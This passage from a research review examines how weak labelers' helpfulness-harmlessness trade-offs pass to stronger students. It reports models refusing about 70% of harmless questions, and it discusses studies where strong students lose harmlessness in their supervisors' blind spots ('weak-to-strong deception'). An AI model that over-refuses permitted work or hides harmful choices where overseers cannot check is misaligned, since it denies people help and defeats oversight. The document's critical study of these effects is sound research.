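A sweep can also miss part of a frontier. Suppose three available models, none of which dominates another, have helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). With weights that sum to 1, the middle model's weighted total is always 0.4, and one of the other two always totals at least 0.5, so a sweep never selects the middle model. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) demonstrates the same failure on frontiers that curve inward. Even on frontiers that curve outward, many weights can lead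 to the same end point, so five evenly spaced weights may produce results bunched together, with none near the labeler's own balance.

### Higher scores can hide more refusals

The axes of these plots are usually average scores from preference models. A comparison by Liang and colleagues shows that a model can improve on both scores and still refuse far more harmless requests. They built one version of their method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot directly on preference pairs, and another with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method. They used GPT-4o to measure how often each version refused harmless factual questions.

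| Model | Training | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | DPO | 1.39 | 3.59 | 16.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PPO | 1.89 | 5.48 | 70.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PPO | 2.47 | 5.93 | 69.8% |

For both Llama models, the PPO version does better on both scores, so it would look like a clear improvement on a frontier plot, but it refuses around 70% of the harmless questions. Its helpfulness score can still be higher because an average score doesn't count refusals. Liang and colleagues report that the PPO version is too conservative. Its refusal threshold has probably moved a long way, but without harmful compliance rates we can't tell whether its ability to distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones changed too.

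Changing the weight on harmlessness can also change how a model refuses. In an example from Chen and colleagues, someone asks for a sexually explicit scene. The model trained with 80% of the weight on harmlessness flatly refuses, while the one trained with equal weights declines but offers to write a romantic scene instead.

Win rates depend on how the judge trades helpfulness against harmlessness. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the judge and told it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. Suppose one method's responses are always one unit more harmless and one unit less helpful than another's. A judge with a coefficient of 1 on each quality would give it a win rate of 50%, but a judge with a coefficient of 1 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness would give it 73%. In eight comparisons at equal weights, Chen and colleagues' method had win rates between 47.0% and 71.1%, with three below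 50%. They reasonably attribute some of the lower win rates to the judge's priority, since at high harmlessness weights their method gave up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness. By the same reasoning, a win rate above 50% doesn't prove that a method has a better frontier.

### Beating another method is not beating the labeler

Chen and colleagues report better trade-offs than two rival methods, and their plots also include the model before alignment training. These comparisons help in choosing a training method, but they don't show whether the student has a better trade-off than its labeler.

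Suppose a labeler has a d' of 1.68, a student trained with an old method has 1.2, and one trained with a new method has 1.5. If all three refuse 20% of harmless requests, the old method's student helps with 36.0% of harmful requests, the new method's student with 25.5%, and the labeler with 20%. If scores for harmful and harmless requests have equal spread, the new method's frontier is better than the old method's and worse than the labeler's at every threshold. A plot without the labeler would show that the new method improves on the old one, but not that its student is still worse than the labeler.

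Formal claims of Pareto optimality usually don't show how a student's trade-off compares with its labeler's, because they compare a model only with others in a given set, which usually doesn't include the labeler. *Which Preferences to Train On?* finds that a single model that takes the desired balance from its prompt reaches a frontier comparable to that of models trained separately for each balance, but this result also compares students only with each other.

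The choice of judge makes the problem worse. Liang and colleagues trained their models on PKU-SafeRLHF and scored them with preference models trained on the same dataset. If the labels in that dataset favor needlessly cautious responses, a student that corrects the bias will score lower for it. The checks with GPT-4o and human rankings reduce this risk, but they also compare only the trained models.

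These plots leave out the labelers because the labelers only chose between responses and wrote none that could be scored. Experimenters can still compare a labeler with its student by having both judge the same pairs and estimating each one's coefficients from its choices.

Bai and colleagues came closest to such a comparison. On about 320 pairs, they measured how often their preference models, the crowdworkers who had supplied the training labels, and the researchers agreed. The largest model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, so the student did slightly better than its labelers if the researchers' choices count as gold labels. But the difference was small, Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was poor, and they reported overall agreement without separating helpfulness from harmlessness.

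## What weak-to-strong studies report

The weak-to-strong experiments closest to refusal decisions use preference pairs, and most treat harmlessness as the skill the labeler passes on. They can show whether a student picks the safer of two responses more often than its labeler does, but it is much harder to tell from them whether the student judges requests better or has only become more cautious.

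### A harmlessness labeler and a second goal

*Super(ficial)-alignment* comes closest to addressing the question, because it adds a goal that conflicts with harmlessness and examines what the student loses. The researchers split CAI-Harmless into three sets of 4,000 pairs, one each for gold labels, weak labels and testing.

The reward-modeling experiments used four sizes of GPT-2 and two larger OPT models. Further experiments trained models directly on the response pairs, using DPO and a related method called SimPO, and added Mistral-7B and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. A model's *confidence* on a pair is the probability it gives to the response marked as better by the gold label, so the model is right when its confidence is at least 50%.

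Each student trained under one of three objectives:

- **No conflict:** The student learns only from the labeler's harmlessness labels.
- **Explicit conflict:** The student learns from the same labels, but whenever it prefers the more harmful response, an extra training term pushes it further in that direction.
- **Implicit conflict:** The student learns from the same labels and from 4,000 pairs that people labeled for helpfulness.

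The implicit conflict is the most realistic of these, but it doesn't show what happens to a labeler's trade-off. The labeler was trained only on harmlessness, and people provided the helpfulness labels. The student's balance between the two goals therefore depends on the experimenters' decision to weight both sets equally, not on any balance the labeler had. The researchers mention using one weak supervisor for both kinds of label, but leave it to future work.

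Because the test covers only harmlessness, it also can't show how much helpfulness a student gained in exchange for any accuracy it lost.

In reward modeling, most students chose the safer response more often than their labelers did, in some cases even when there was a conflict. Results were worse with SimPO, where students of the two smallest GPT-2 labelers were less accurate than their labelers. This would make PGR negative wherever the ceiling model beat the labeler. Students of larger labelers did not consistently outperform their labelers either.

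### The deception score

The researchers were less interested in how much harmlessness the student lost than in where it lost it. They counted a model as knowing a pair if its confidence was at least 75% after training on gold labels. A pair is *lost* if the student is right about it without a conflict and wrong with one. They then calculated:

deception score = lost pairs that the strong model knows and the labeler doesn't ÷ all lost pairs

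For example, if a conflict makes a student get 200 pairs wrong, and 60 of those pairs count as known for the ceiling model but not for the labeler, the deception score is 0.3.

In reward modeling, the scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the labeler was the smallest GPT-2. They rose with the student's capability and fell with the labeler's. The researchers suggest that a strong model can identify cases outside its labeler's knowledge and is more likely to sacrifice harmlessness there, where the labeler wouldn't detect it.

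The score measures only where the losses occur. It would be 0.3 whether the student lost 20 pairs or 2,000. It also ignores pairs that changed from wrong to right. If the student in the example lost 200 pairs and gained 180 others, its accuracy on 4,000 pairs would fall by only half a percentage point.

Some losses would occur without any conflict. Two students trained on the same labels from different random starting points would disagree about some close pairs, and those disagreements would count as losses. The researchers ran each experiment once because of the cost, so their results don't show how large this effect is.

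### A plainer explanation for the losses

An example in the study suggests another explanation. A user asks how to steal electricity from a utility company. One response lists methods, and the other, safer response describes legal ways to get affordable energy.

| Model | Confidence in the safer response |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 labeler | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B trained on gold labels | 0.99 |
| Mistral-7B student, no conflict | 0.53 |
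| Mistral-7B student, implicit conflict | 0.30 |

This pair counts toward the deception score because the gold-trained Mistral model was almost certain of the answer and the labeler was not. But the gold-trained model is a different copy from the student. Before the helpfulness data was added, the student favored the right answer by only a small margin, so a modest change made it wrong.

The response that lists methods answers the question more directly, so training on helpfulness could well make it more attractive to the student. In the exchange-rate model, this would be an increase in the coefficient on helpfulness. The student's log-odds of choosing the safer response fell by 0.97, from 0.12 to −0.85. A drop of that size would reverse the student's choice only on pairs where it had favored the safer response with less than about 72% confidence.

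Those are likely to be the pairs the labeler was uncertain about, because the student learned from the labeler's answers. Where the labels were mixed or uncertain, the student ended up near 50%. In the following invented test of 1,000 pairs, the student's confidence when there is no conflict roughly follows the labeler's, and helpfulness training lowers the log-odds on every pair by 0.97.

| Labeler knows the pair | Gold-trained strong model knows it | Pairs | Student's confidence, no conflict | Student's confidence, with conflict |
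|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 500 | 90% | 77% |
| Yes | No | 100 | 80% | 60% |
| No | Yes | 200 | 60% | 36% |
| No | No | 200 | 60% | 36% |

The student loses 400 pairs, and the gold-trained strong model gets half of them right, so the deception score is 0.5. But the conflict affected every pair equally, and the student used no information about what its labeler could detect. Under the definitions for preference pairs, this student has shifted its trade-off toward helpfulness.

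The training procedure also doesn't reward the student for making mistakes that the labeler can't detect, because the labeler labels the data once and never receives the student's answers.

The explicit conflict needs a different explanation, because it involves no helpfulness data. Let q be the labeler's probability for the safer response and p the student's. In reward modeling, while p is below 0.5, the student's training penalty on that pair is:

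−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p) − α ln(1 − p)

The first two terms are ordinary cross-entropy, and the last adds the push toward harm. The penalty is lowest at p = q ÷ (1 + α), and the main experiments set α to 0.5. If the labeler's probability is 0.6, the student's probability settles at 0.4 and the student stays wrong. If the labeler's probability is 0.9, the lowest point would be at 0.6, so the student's probability rises past 0.5. The added term then switches off, and the student's probability continues toward 0.9.

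A student can therefore get stuck on the wrong side only when the labeler's probability is below 0.75, which is also the study's cutoff for counting a pair as unknown to the labeler. The calculation treats each pair separately, whereas a real student generalizes across pairs. It also doesn't apply to SimPO or DPO, which use other formulas. But in reward modeling, the explicit objective itself tends to produce losses on the pairs where the deception score counts them.

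### How far the controls go

The researchers compared each student with one trained on the same weak labels without a conflict, so that mistakes caused only by bad labels would not count as losses. In a separate analysis, they used the gold-trained model as the reference and again found losses on pairs unknown to the labeler, but acknowledged that wrong labels alone could explain these losses. The main pattern also held at knowledge thresholds of 70%, 80% and 85%, with both DPO and SimPO, and across model families.

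They also considered whether stronger students get higher deception scores only because they know more. With the largest GPT-2 as the labeler, they compared the deception score with the share of all test pairs that the student knew and the labeler didn't. The score grew faster than this share, so they concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

The plainer explanation can also account for faster growth. Suppose a stronger model in the invented test knows 300 of the 400 pairs that the labeler doesn't, instead of 200. The share of all pairs that the model knows and the labeler doesn't rises by 10 points, from 20% to 30%, but the deception score rises by 25 points, from 0.5 to 0.75. The score rises faster because its denominator contains only lost pairs, none of which the labeler knows. Both figures still grow by half, so faster proportional growth would need another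 explanation.

Filtering the labels didn't help much. When the researchers kept only the pairs the labeler got right with at least 75% confidence, deception scores stayed about as high. They took this as a sign that students find out what their labelers don't know in some subtler way. However, a student trained only on easy pairs may remain unsure about hard ones, so its answers on those change first when a second goal appears.

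Scores did fall when the labeler trained a medium-sized intermediate model, which then labeled data for Mistral-7B. The researchers suggest that the intermediate model can judge some of the pairs that the original labeler couldn't, which leaves less room for deception. The scores could also have fallen because better labels move the student's confidence further from 50%, so fewer pairs change.

A more direct test would compare pairs on which the no-conflict student was equally confident. If the student lost more of the pairs the labeler didn't know than of the pairs the labeler knew, that would count against the simpler explanation. The appendix plots show the confidence of the gold-trained labeler and strong model on each pair, but not the student's confidence before the conflict.

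The simpler explanation seems more likely because it requires only a shifted balance and uncertain labels. But where the losses occur matters even if the student has no intent. A supervisor that checked only the responses it could judge confidently would miss many of the harmful choices that a second goal introduced, and more as the gap in ability grew.

A smaller experiment replaced harmlessness with honesty. The prompts were unanswerable questions, which an honest model should decline, and GPT-4 generated the preferred responses. Adding 2,000 helpfulness pairs again produced losses where the labeler lacked knowledge. This experiment is closer to a refusal decision than the main ones, but all 400 test examples were unanswerable questions, so a student that had learned to prefer declining every question could do very well on them.

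### Longer training brings the student closer to its labeler

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used CAI-Harmless with the same three-way split but no conflicting goal. Their models were four sizes of GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 70 million to one billion parameters. They measured accuracy and *calibration*, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model has an expected calibration error of 0 if it is right on 90% of the pairs where it is 90% confident, and likewise at every other confidence level.

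More capable labelers generally produced more accurate students. Larger students tended to be worse calibrated, and their calibration error first fell and then rose as the labeler became more capable.

Training time alone can move a student from improving on its labeler to copying it, or to doing worse. When Yao and colleagues trained students on labels from the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models for more passes through the data, the students became less accurate but better calibrated, which brought them closer to their labelers on both measures. The largest GPT-2 student eventually fell below its labeler's accuracy of 90.95%.

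Their theory gives limits on how far the student's calibration can move. If d is the average divergence of the student's probabilities from the labeler's (a measure called KL divergence), then for a choice between two responses:

difference in calibration error ≤ √(1 − e^(−d))

The limit is loose unless the two models agree very closely. Suppose the labeler gives every pair a probability of 60% and the student gives 67%, so that d is about 0.01. Their calibration errors can then differ by up to about 0.10. The smallest GPT-2 labeler had a calibration error of 0.042, so with the same d, its student's error could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.14.

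A student's calibration can change without changing its choices. Suppose a student is 90% confident on every pair and right on 90% of them. Doubling its log-odds would raise its confidence to 98.8% and its calibration error from 0 to 0.088, but it would still choose the same response in every pair. But such a change could move the operating point of a classifier that refuses above a fixed probability. Calibration results are therefore a reason to sweep the threshold, but they don't show whether a student leans toward caution.

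Another of their theorems shows that, under certain conditions, the student's error is lower than the labeler's by at least the amount the two models disagree. Their disagreement might therefore be used to measure improvement without gold labels. Yao and colleagues confirmed on artificial data that the gain was close to the disagreement. But the proof requires a student that can represent the correct answers exactly, or nearly so, and a training loss that measures divergence in the opposite direction from ordinary cross-entropy. With the ordinary direction, it needs a further assumption. Li and Cai's result that unlabeled data can't generally reveal an improvement still applies when nobody can check these conditions.

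This dataset also leaves little room for a student to improve. After training on gold labels, the Pythia model with 70 million parameters chose the safer response on 92.45% of the test pairs. Since such a small model does this well, the preferred responses are probably easy to recognize, perhaps from their cautious wording. The labelers already score above 90%, so their gap to the ceiling model is probably too small for PGR to be reliable.

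### Confident errors where the labeler is unsure

In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for confident mistakes in the labeler's blind spots. The labeler was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the student was an 8-billion-parameter one. Each dataset provided 5,000 pairs for training the labeler, 5,000 for weak labels and 5,000 for testing. The HH-RLHF pairs came from the harmlessness half of that dataset. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the gold label was the safer response.

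The researchers trained the labeler and the student each with either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to write the preferred responses, or reinforcement learning (RL) with a reward model, giving four combinations for each dataset. They measured *blind-spot deception*, the share of the student's errors where the student's confidence in the correct response was below 25% and the labeler's was between 25% and 75%.

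This quantity differs from the deception score in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. It is measured without a conflicting goal and counts all of the student's errors, not just those caused by a conflict. It also leaves out pairs that the labeler got confidently wrong, whereas the deception score counts them as unknown to the labeler. The numbers from the two studies therefore can't be compared.

The accuracies in the table are calculated from the error counts that Osooli and colleagues published.

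| Dataset | Labeler's training | Student's training | Student's accuracy | Variance of student's confidence | Blind-spot deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT | SFT | 50.1% | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT | RL | 49.7% | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RL | SFT | 50.0% | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RL | RL | 53.2% | 0.088 | 0.457 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT | SFT | 50.2% | 0.025 | 0.023 |
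| HH-RLHF | SFT | RL | 44.0% | 0.041 | 0.162 |
| HH-RLHF | RL | SFT | 50.0% | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF | RL | RL | 45.6% | 0.050 | 0.073 |

Osooli and colleagues emphasize that students with more variable confidence had more blind-spot deception (the last two columns). The rank correlation was 0.929 across the eight rows, or 0.893 without the most extreme row. They suggest using the variance in confidence as an early warning.

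The accuracy column is a bigger concern. Guessing between two responses would score 50%. Five of the eight students were indistinguishable from guessing, and two preferred the more harmful response more often than not. The student with by far the most blind-spot deception was also the most accurate. These results are weak evidence of how a student's judgment of harm goes wrong, because there is little sign that the students had learned to judge harm.

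The study's confidence measure may be partly responsible. It compares how probable each response's words are, on average, under the model. A fluent harmful answer may therefore score higher than an awkward safe one, even if the model would never write the harmful answer itself. Testing what the students write could give very different safety results.

The correlation may also be partly built in, since a student whose confidence varies more widely between pairs will make confident errors more often even if its judgment is no worse. Osooli and colleagues say that their variance comes from repeated rounds of labeling and differs from the spread of confidence across test pairs, which they list separately. But the listed spreads appear to be in the wrong order. They list a standard deviation of 0.117 for the most extreme student, which would allow at most 18% of pairs to have a confidence below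 25%, yet that student's blind-spot errors alone make up 21% of all pairs.

If the entries for each dataset are reversed, the contradiction disappears and every squared standard deviation is within 10% of the corresponding variance in the table. The variance is therefore probably very close to the spread across pairs, and its link with confident errors is much less informative than it looks.

On HH-RLHF, the RL student with an SFT labeler had more than twice as much blind-spot deception as the RL student with an RL labeler, even though its confidence varied less, so the spread of confidence alone doesn't explain the difference. The labeler's training seems to affect which pairs it is uncertain about, and therefore which of the student's errors fall among those pairs. Osooli and colleagues treat this as exploratory and say that their measure doesn't prove strategic intent.

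### When the labeler learns too

Some methods change the labeler during training, which complicates any comparison with it. *MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) used three labelers with seven or eight billion parameters each and a Llama 2 student with 70 billion. The student first trains on answers written by the labelers. In later rounds, it learns to prefer the labelers' answers to bad answers written by a deliberately misaligned copy of itself. Each labeler learns from the student's answers in the same way. Lyu and colleagues report that both the student and the labelers improved, and that adding labelers helped.

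Suppose a labeler and its student both start at 20% over-refusal and 20% harmful compliance, and both end at 10% on each. Comparing their final rates would suggest that the student copied its labeler, even though it clearly improved on the labeler that supplied the first labels. An experiment of this kind therefore has to measure the labeler's original operating point as well as its final one.

Two details of the method could also affect the trade-off. When several labelers answer a prompt, the student learns from the answer it can predict best. If stock refusals are easy to predict, this rule could favor them, however the labelers usually balance helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers also kept only those PKU-SafeRLHF examples in which the preferred response was safe. This is sensible for training a safe model, but it removes the cases where people preferred an unsafe response, which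 are some of the clearest conflicts between the two goals.

The experiments covered both helpfulness and harmlessness, but they sampled separately from the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF, so they don't test conflicts between the two goals.

### Safety properties that transfer differently

A student can take on one property of its labeler without another. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) tested whether fairness, robustness and privacy pass from weak models to strong ones. Fairness and robustness to deliberate attacks and unfamiliar data transferred much better when the researchers added a term for that property to both models' training. Privacy showed no sign of transfer.

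These results can be hard to attribute to the labels. If the student's own training includes a term that rewards fairness, some of its fairness may come from that term. Similarly, if a student were trained on a cautious labeler's judgments with an extra penalty for harmful answers, some of its caution might come from the penalty, so its caution wouldn't show what it had learned from the labels.

*SafeSteer* (2026) reports that a student did not inherit its teacher's over-refusal. The researchers steered a model so strongly toward refusal that it declined nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, then used it to teach a student. Neither the student nor the original model over-refused on the same instructions, and the result was the same with four base models.

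The contrast with Dong and colleagues' students, which took on most of their steered copies' readiness to act, shows that a student can learn from a teacher without adopting its threshold. The choice of training requests may explain the difference. If the training examples show the teacher refusing only harmful requests, they give the student no direct evidence that the teacher would also refuse harmless ones. In an ordinary weak-to-strong experiment, the labeler judges both kinds, so its needless refusals enter the training data.

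The test in *SafeSteer* was also fairly easy. The instructions came from AlpacaEval, a general collection of requests, rather than a set designed to look dangerous. The researchers detected the student's refusals by searching for common phrases, and used a model as an additional judge only for the teacher. A student might pass this test and still refuse many of the borderline requests in XSTest or OR-Bench. The experiment was also not weak-to-strong, since the teacher differed from its student in willingness to refuse and was not a less capable model.

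### What the harmlessness studies measured

The table compares the three studies that trained students on weak harmlessness labels and examined the students' errors or calibration. All three measured choices between responses, so none has an over-refusal rate or a harmful compliance rate. Two varied a confidence cutoff, but only to change which pairs counted as known or which errors counted as confident. This doesn't change what the student would do, so it isn't a threshold sweep.

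| Measurement | *Super(ficial)-alignment* | Yao and colleagues | Osooli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refusal errors | No | No | No |
| Gold labels for both goals | Harmlessness in training and testing, helpfulness in training only | Harmlessness only | Harmlessness only |
| Labeler's own result | Harmlessness accuracy | Harmlessness accuracy and calibration error | Confidence statistics, but no accuracy |
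| Threshold sweep | No | No | No |
| PGR | Not given, but the plots include a ceiling model | Not given, but the plots include a ceiling model | Not given, and no ceiling model |

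## Designing an experiment that separates the three outcomes

The experiment below would measure both refusal error rates for a labeler and its student, which could show whether the student copied, shifted or improved the labeler's trade-off. No one seems to have run this experiment, and the example results are invented, but the statistical methods come from existing work.

The main idea is to train students on labelers that differ only in their thresholds. With a single labeler, a student could match the labeler's error rates by coincidence. For example, if a strong model tended to end up with a 20% rate for each type of error after any training, it would look like a perfect copy of a labeler with those rates.

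### Three labelers from one weak model

The models only decide whether to answer or refuse each request, so no judge has to score written responses. Harmful compliance here means deciding to answer a harmful request.

1. The experimenters fine-tune a small model on gold labels to reply "refuse" or "answer" to each request. Its probability of replying "refuse" is its score.
2. On a separate set of prompts, they find the cutoffs at which the small model refuses 40%, 20% and 7.6% of harmless requests.
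3. They apply all three cutoffs to a new set of training prompts, half of them harmful. This gives three sets of labels for the same prompts.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of a strong pretrained model on each set. They repeat this with at least five *seeds*, numbers that fix the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.
5. They test every model on the same new prompts. Each student refuses when its probability of "refuse" is above 0.5, and a sweep of that cutoff gives its whole curve.

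If the small model has a d' of 1.68 and its scores have equal spread, the labelers have these operating points:

| Labeler | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | 7.6% | −0.59 |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Permissive | 7.6% | 40% | +0.59 |

A real model won't match these rates exactly, but that doesn't matter if the experimenters use the thresholds they measure. All three labelers rank requests in the same order, so they discriminate equally well even if unequal spread makes their d' values differ.

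The labels have to be plain "refuse" or "answer". If the students trained on the small model's probabilities, as in Burns and colleagues' language experiments, all three would receive identical labels and have no threshold to learn. With plain labels, the cautious and permissive labelers disagree on about a third of the prompts.

The mix of harmful and harmless prompts must be the same for every student, because the mix alone can move a threshold. All students should also train for the same length of time. None should stop when its accuracy on gold labels peaks, because that would let gold labels influence training.

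### How far the threshold carries over

The main result is the slope of a line through three points that plot the student's c against the labeler's c. For example, the students of the cautious, neutral and permissive labelers might have c values of −0.40, −0.10 and +0.20.

slope = (0.20 − (−0.40)) ÷ (0.59 − (−0.59)) = 0.51

The students' thresholds differ by about half as much as their labelers' thresholds do. The students' average c is −0.10, so they also lean slightly toward refusal whichever labeler they learn from. A slope of 1 with an average of 0 would mean that each student had its labeler's threshold, while a slope of 0 would mean that the labeler's threshold made no difference.

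The neutral student shows whether the three points lie on a straight line. If they don't, the students may follow a cautious labeler more closely than a permissive one, or the reverse. The neutral student doesn't affect the slope, because the labelers' thresholds are evenly spaced.

The slope can exceed 1 even if students don't exaggerate their labelers' leanings. Suppose the students improve to a d' of 2.56 but refuse the same share of test requests as their labelers. The cautious labeler refuses 66.2% of a balanced test. A student with the higher d' needs a c of −0.87 to refuse that many, and the slope is then about 1.5. The experimenters should therefore also report overall refusal rates.

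The experimenters should measure improvement separately, as the student's d' minus the labeler's. They should check it by comparing the student's and labeler's harmful compliance at the same over-refusal rate. This is easy here because the labeler produces a score, and the experimenters can set its threshold at any value.

### What each control rules out

The three students start from the same strong model, which can explain what they have in common but not how they differ. If all three end up with a c of −0.10 and the strong model had a c of −0.10 before training, the weak labels probably didn't cause the lean.

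The student in *SafeSteer*, for example, may have kept its original behavior, since the original model didn't over-refuse either. *Safe Transformer* (2026) gives a clearer case. It adds an internal switch that marks a request as safe or unsafe. With the switch set to "safe", the trained model answered 95.2% of safe XSTest prompts and refused 39.0% of unsafe ones. The base model answered 94.8% and refused 42.0%, so training had changed very little.

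Measuring the strong model before training also shows whether it already discriminated better than the labeler. It may well have, since Burns and colleagues found that the largest models did about as well on many tasks with five correct examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning. A pretrained model may need a few such examples to understand the task, and they should include equal numbers of refusals and answers.

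A ceiling model, trained on gold labels for the same prompts, shows whether there was room to improve. If its d' is no higher than the labeler's, we can learn little about weak labels from a student's failure to improve. If the ceiling model's c shows the same lean toward refusal as that of the student trained on weak labels, the cause is probably the strong model or the training method.

The next control keeps each labeler's error rates but makes its mistakes random. To imitate the cautious labeler, the experimenters start from gold labels, then relabel a random 40% of the harmless prompts as "refuse" and a random 7.6% of the harmful ones as "answer". A student can't predict these mistakes, so it should tell harmful prompts from harmless ones better than a student of the real labeler does. If both students have the same d', the real labeler's mistakes were probably no easier to learn than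 noise. If the student of the real labeler does worse, it has probably learned some of those mistakes.

Burns and colleagues found that student performance varied widely across several sets of labels that had the same accuracy but different kinds of mistakes. When the wrong labels were all on the longest prompts, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a weak model's errors.

Random mistakes can also pass on a threshold. Suppose a student learns exactly how often the labels for similar-looking requests say "refuse". If a share q of those requests is harmful, labels with the cautious labeler's error rates say "refuse" this often:

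share refused = q × 92.4% + (1 − q) × 40%

The share passes 50%, and the student starts to refuse, once q is above 19%. With the permissive labeler's error rates, q has to be above 81%. For a student with a d' of 3.29, these points correspond to c values of −0.44 and +0.44, which give a slope of 0.75. A high slope may therefore mean only that students have learned how often the label is "refuse", rather than which borderline requests their labeler refuses. Comparing the slopes for real and random mistakes helps to tell the two apart.

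The last check is how often the student agrees with its labeler on requests that the labeler got wrong. Suppose the neutral labeler wrongly refuses 200 harmless test prompts, and its student refuses 120 of them. Almost any model would refuse some of those prompts, so the fair comparison is with the student trained on random mistakes. If that student refuses 50 of the same 200, the first student's 70 extra refusals are good evidence of imitation.

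With five seeds, the experiment needs 35 fine-tuning runs, which is feasible with models of a few billion parameters. Fifteen runs train students on the real labelers' labels, 15 train students on labels with random mistakes, and 5 train ceiling models.

### How many prompts the test needs

*Statistical primer*, an introduction to sample-size calculations, gives a standard formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of prompts for each model is:

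n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here m is the average of p₁ and p₂. Detecting a fall in harmful compliance from 20% to 10% takes about 200 harmful prompts per model.

That result would show that harmful compliance changed, but not why. The mixed student from earlier helps with 10% of harmful requests and refuses 30% of harmless ones. Its labeler would have helped with 12.3% of harmful requests at the same over-refusal rate, so a student that had only shifted would also help with 12.3%. Distinguishing 10% from 12.3% takes about 2,900 harmful prompts per model.

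A large improvement is much easier to detect. The improved student helps with 10% of harmful requests and refuses 10% of harmless ones. At the same refusal rate on harmless requests, the labeler would help with 34.4% of harmful ones. About 45 harmful prompts per model would be enough to detect that difference.

These figures assume that each model gets different prompts. Testing both on the same prompts usually takes fewer, because some requests are hard for every model, and errors that both models make cancel out in the comparison. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in noise and gives a sample-size formula for it. If the labeler and the mixed student both fail on the same 8% of harmful prompts, the formula requires about 930 prompts instead of 2,900. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, using the same prompts barely reduces the number needed.

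McNemar's test makes the reason clear. Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, describe it for listening experiments, but it works for any paired yes-or-no answers. It ignores prompts on which the two models give the same answer and compares the two kinds of disagreement:

X² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

In this formula, b and c are counts, and c is unrelated to the threshold. Suppose that, of 1,000 harmful prompts, the labeler alone helps with 43, the student alone helps with 20, and both help with 80. Then X² is 8.4, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If both helped with only 12 of the same prompts, with the same totals for each model, the counts would be 111 and 88, and X² would be 2.7. The difference in harmful compliance is 2.3 percentage points in both cases. Düvel and Kopiez recommend the exact version of the test,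 which uses the binomial distribution.

Claiming that a student has *not* improved requires a different calculation, since a non-significant difference may only mean that the test was too small. The experimenters have to choose a range in advance, such as ±0.2 in d', and show that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. If the true difference is zero and the models' mistakes are unrelated, they need about 1,750 prompts of each kind for an 80% chance of showing this. Even that range is fairly generous, because at 20% over-refusal, a gain of 0.2 in d' would reduce harmful compliance from 20% to 14.9%. Narrowing the range to ±0.1 would take four times as many prompts.

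| What the experimenters want to show | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Harmful compliance fell from 20% to 10% | About 200 harmful per model |
| 10% differs from 12.3%, different prompts | About 2,900 harmful per model |
| 10% differs from 12.3%, same prompts, 8% shared failures | About 930 harmful |
| Equal d' to within 0.2, no benefit from pairing | About 1,750 harmful and 1,750 harmless |

Existing collections would supply some of the requests needed. HarmBench, which Gupta and Tanwisuth used, has 400 harmful requests. XSTest adds 200 and OR-Bench 655, for a total of 1,255. That is enough to distinguish the mixed student from a pure shift if pairing works well, but too few to establish equal d' to within 0.2 if pairing doesn't help.

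The slope takes fewer prompts to measure because the labelers' thresholds are so far apart. If the students' error rates are close to their labelers', the slope's margin of error is about ±0.19 with 200 prompts of each kind and about ±0.08 with 1,000. The need to detect small improvements in discrimination therefore determines the size of the test.

Estimates of d' are also less precise for models with a strong lean. In an example with 14 trials of each kind from Schwarz (2021), *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance*, two results have almost the same d', but its standard error is 0.50 with a neutral threshold and 0.61 with a lax one. Only the first result is clearly better than chance. The difference is smaller for the labelers proposed here: with 1,000 prompts of each kind, the standard error of d' is 0.064 for the neutral labeler and 0.071 for the other two.

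### Intervals that keep the pairing

A *paired bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty of the slope, or of a comparison at matched over-refusal rates, by repeatedly resampling the test set. It is useful here because no simple formula gives that uncertainty.

1. Draw harmful prompts at random from the test, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Do the same for harmless prompts.
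2. Take every model's answers to the drawn prompts, so that all models still face the same test.
3. Recalculate the error rates, d', c, the slope and the matched comparison.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each quantity is its interval.

Miller considers a bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average but accepts it for complicated estimates, which these are. Step 3 has to include the matching because the over-refusal rate used to match the models is itself uncertain. With 1,000 harmless prompts, the mixed student's 30% over-refusal rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Moving that far along the labeler's curve changes the predicted harmful compliance by 0.85 points, more than a third of the 2.3-point effect.

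If the test contains several versions of one request, the bootstrap should draw them together. Miller found that grouping related questions made the standard error about three times as large on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for this kind of analysis.

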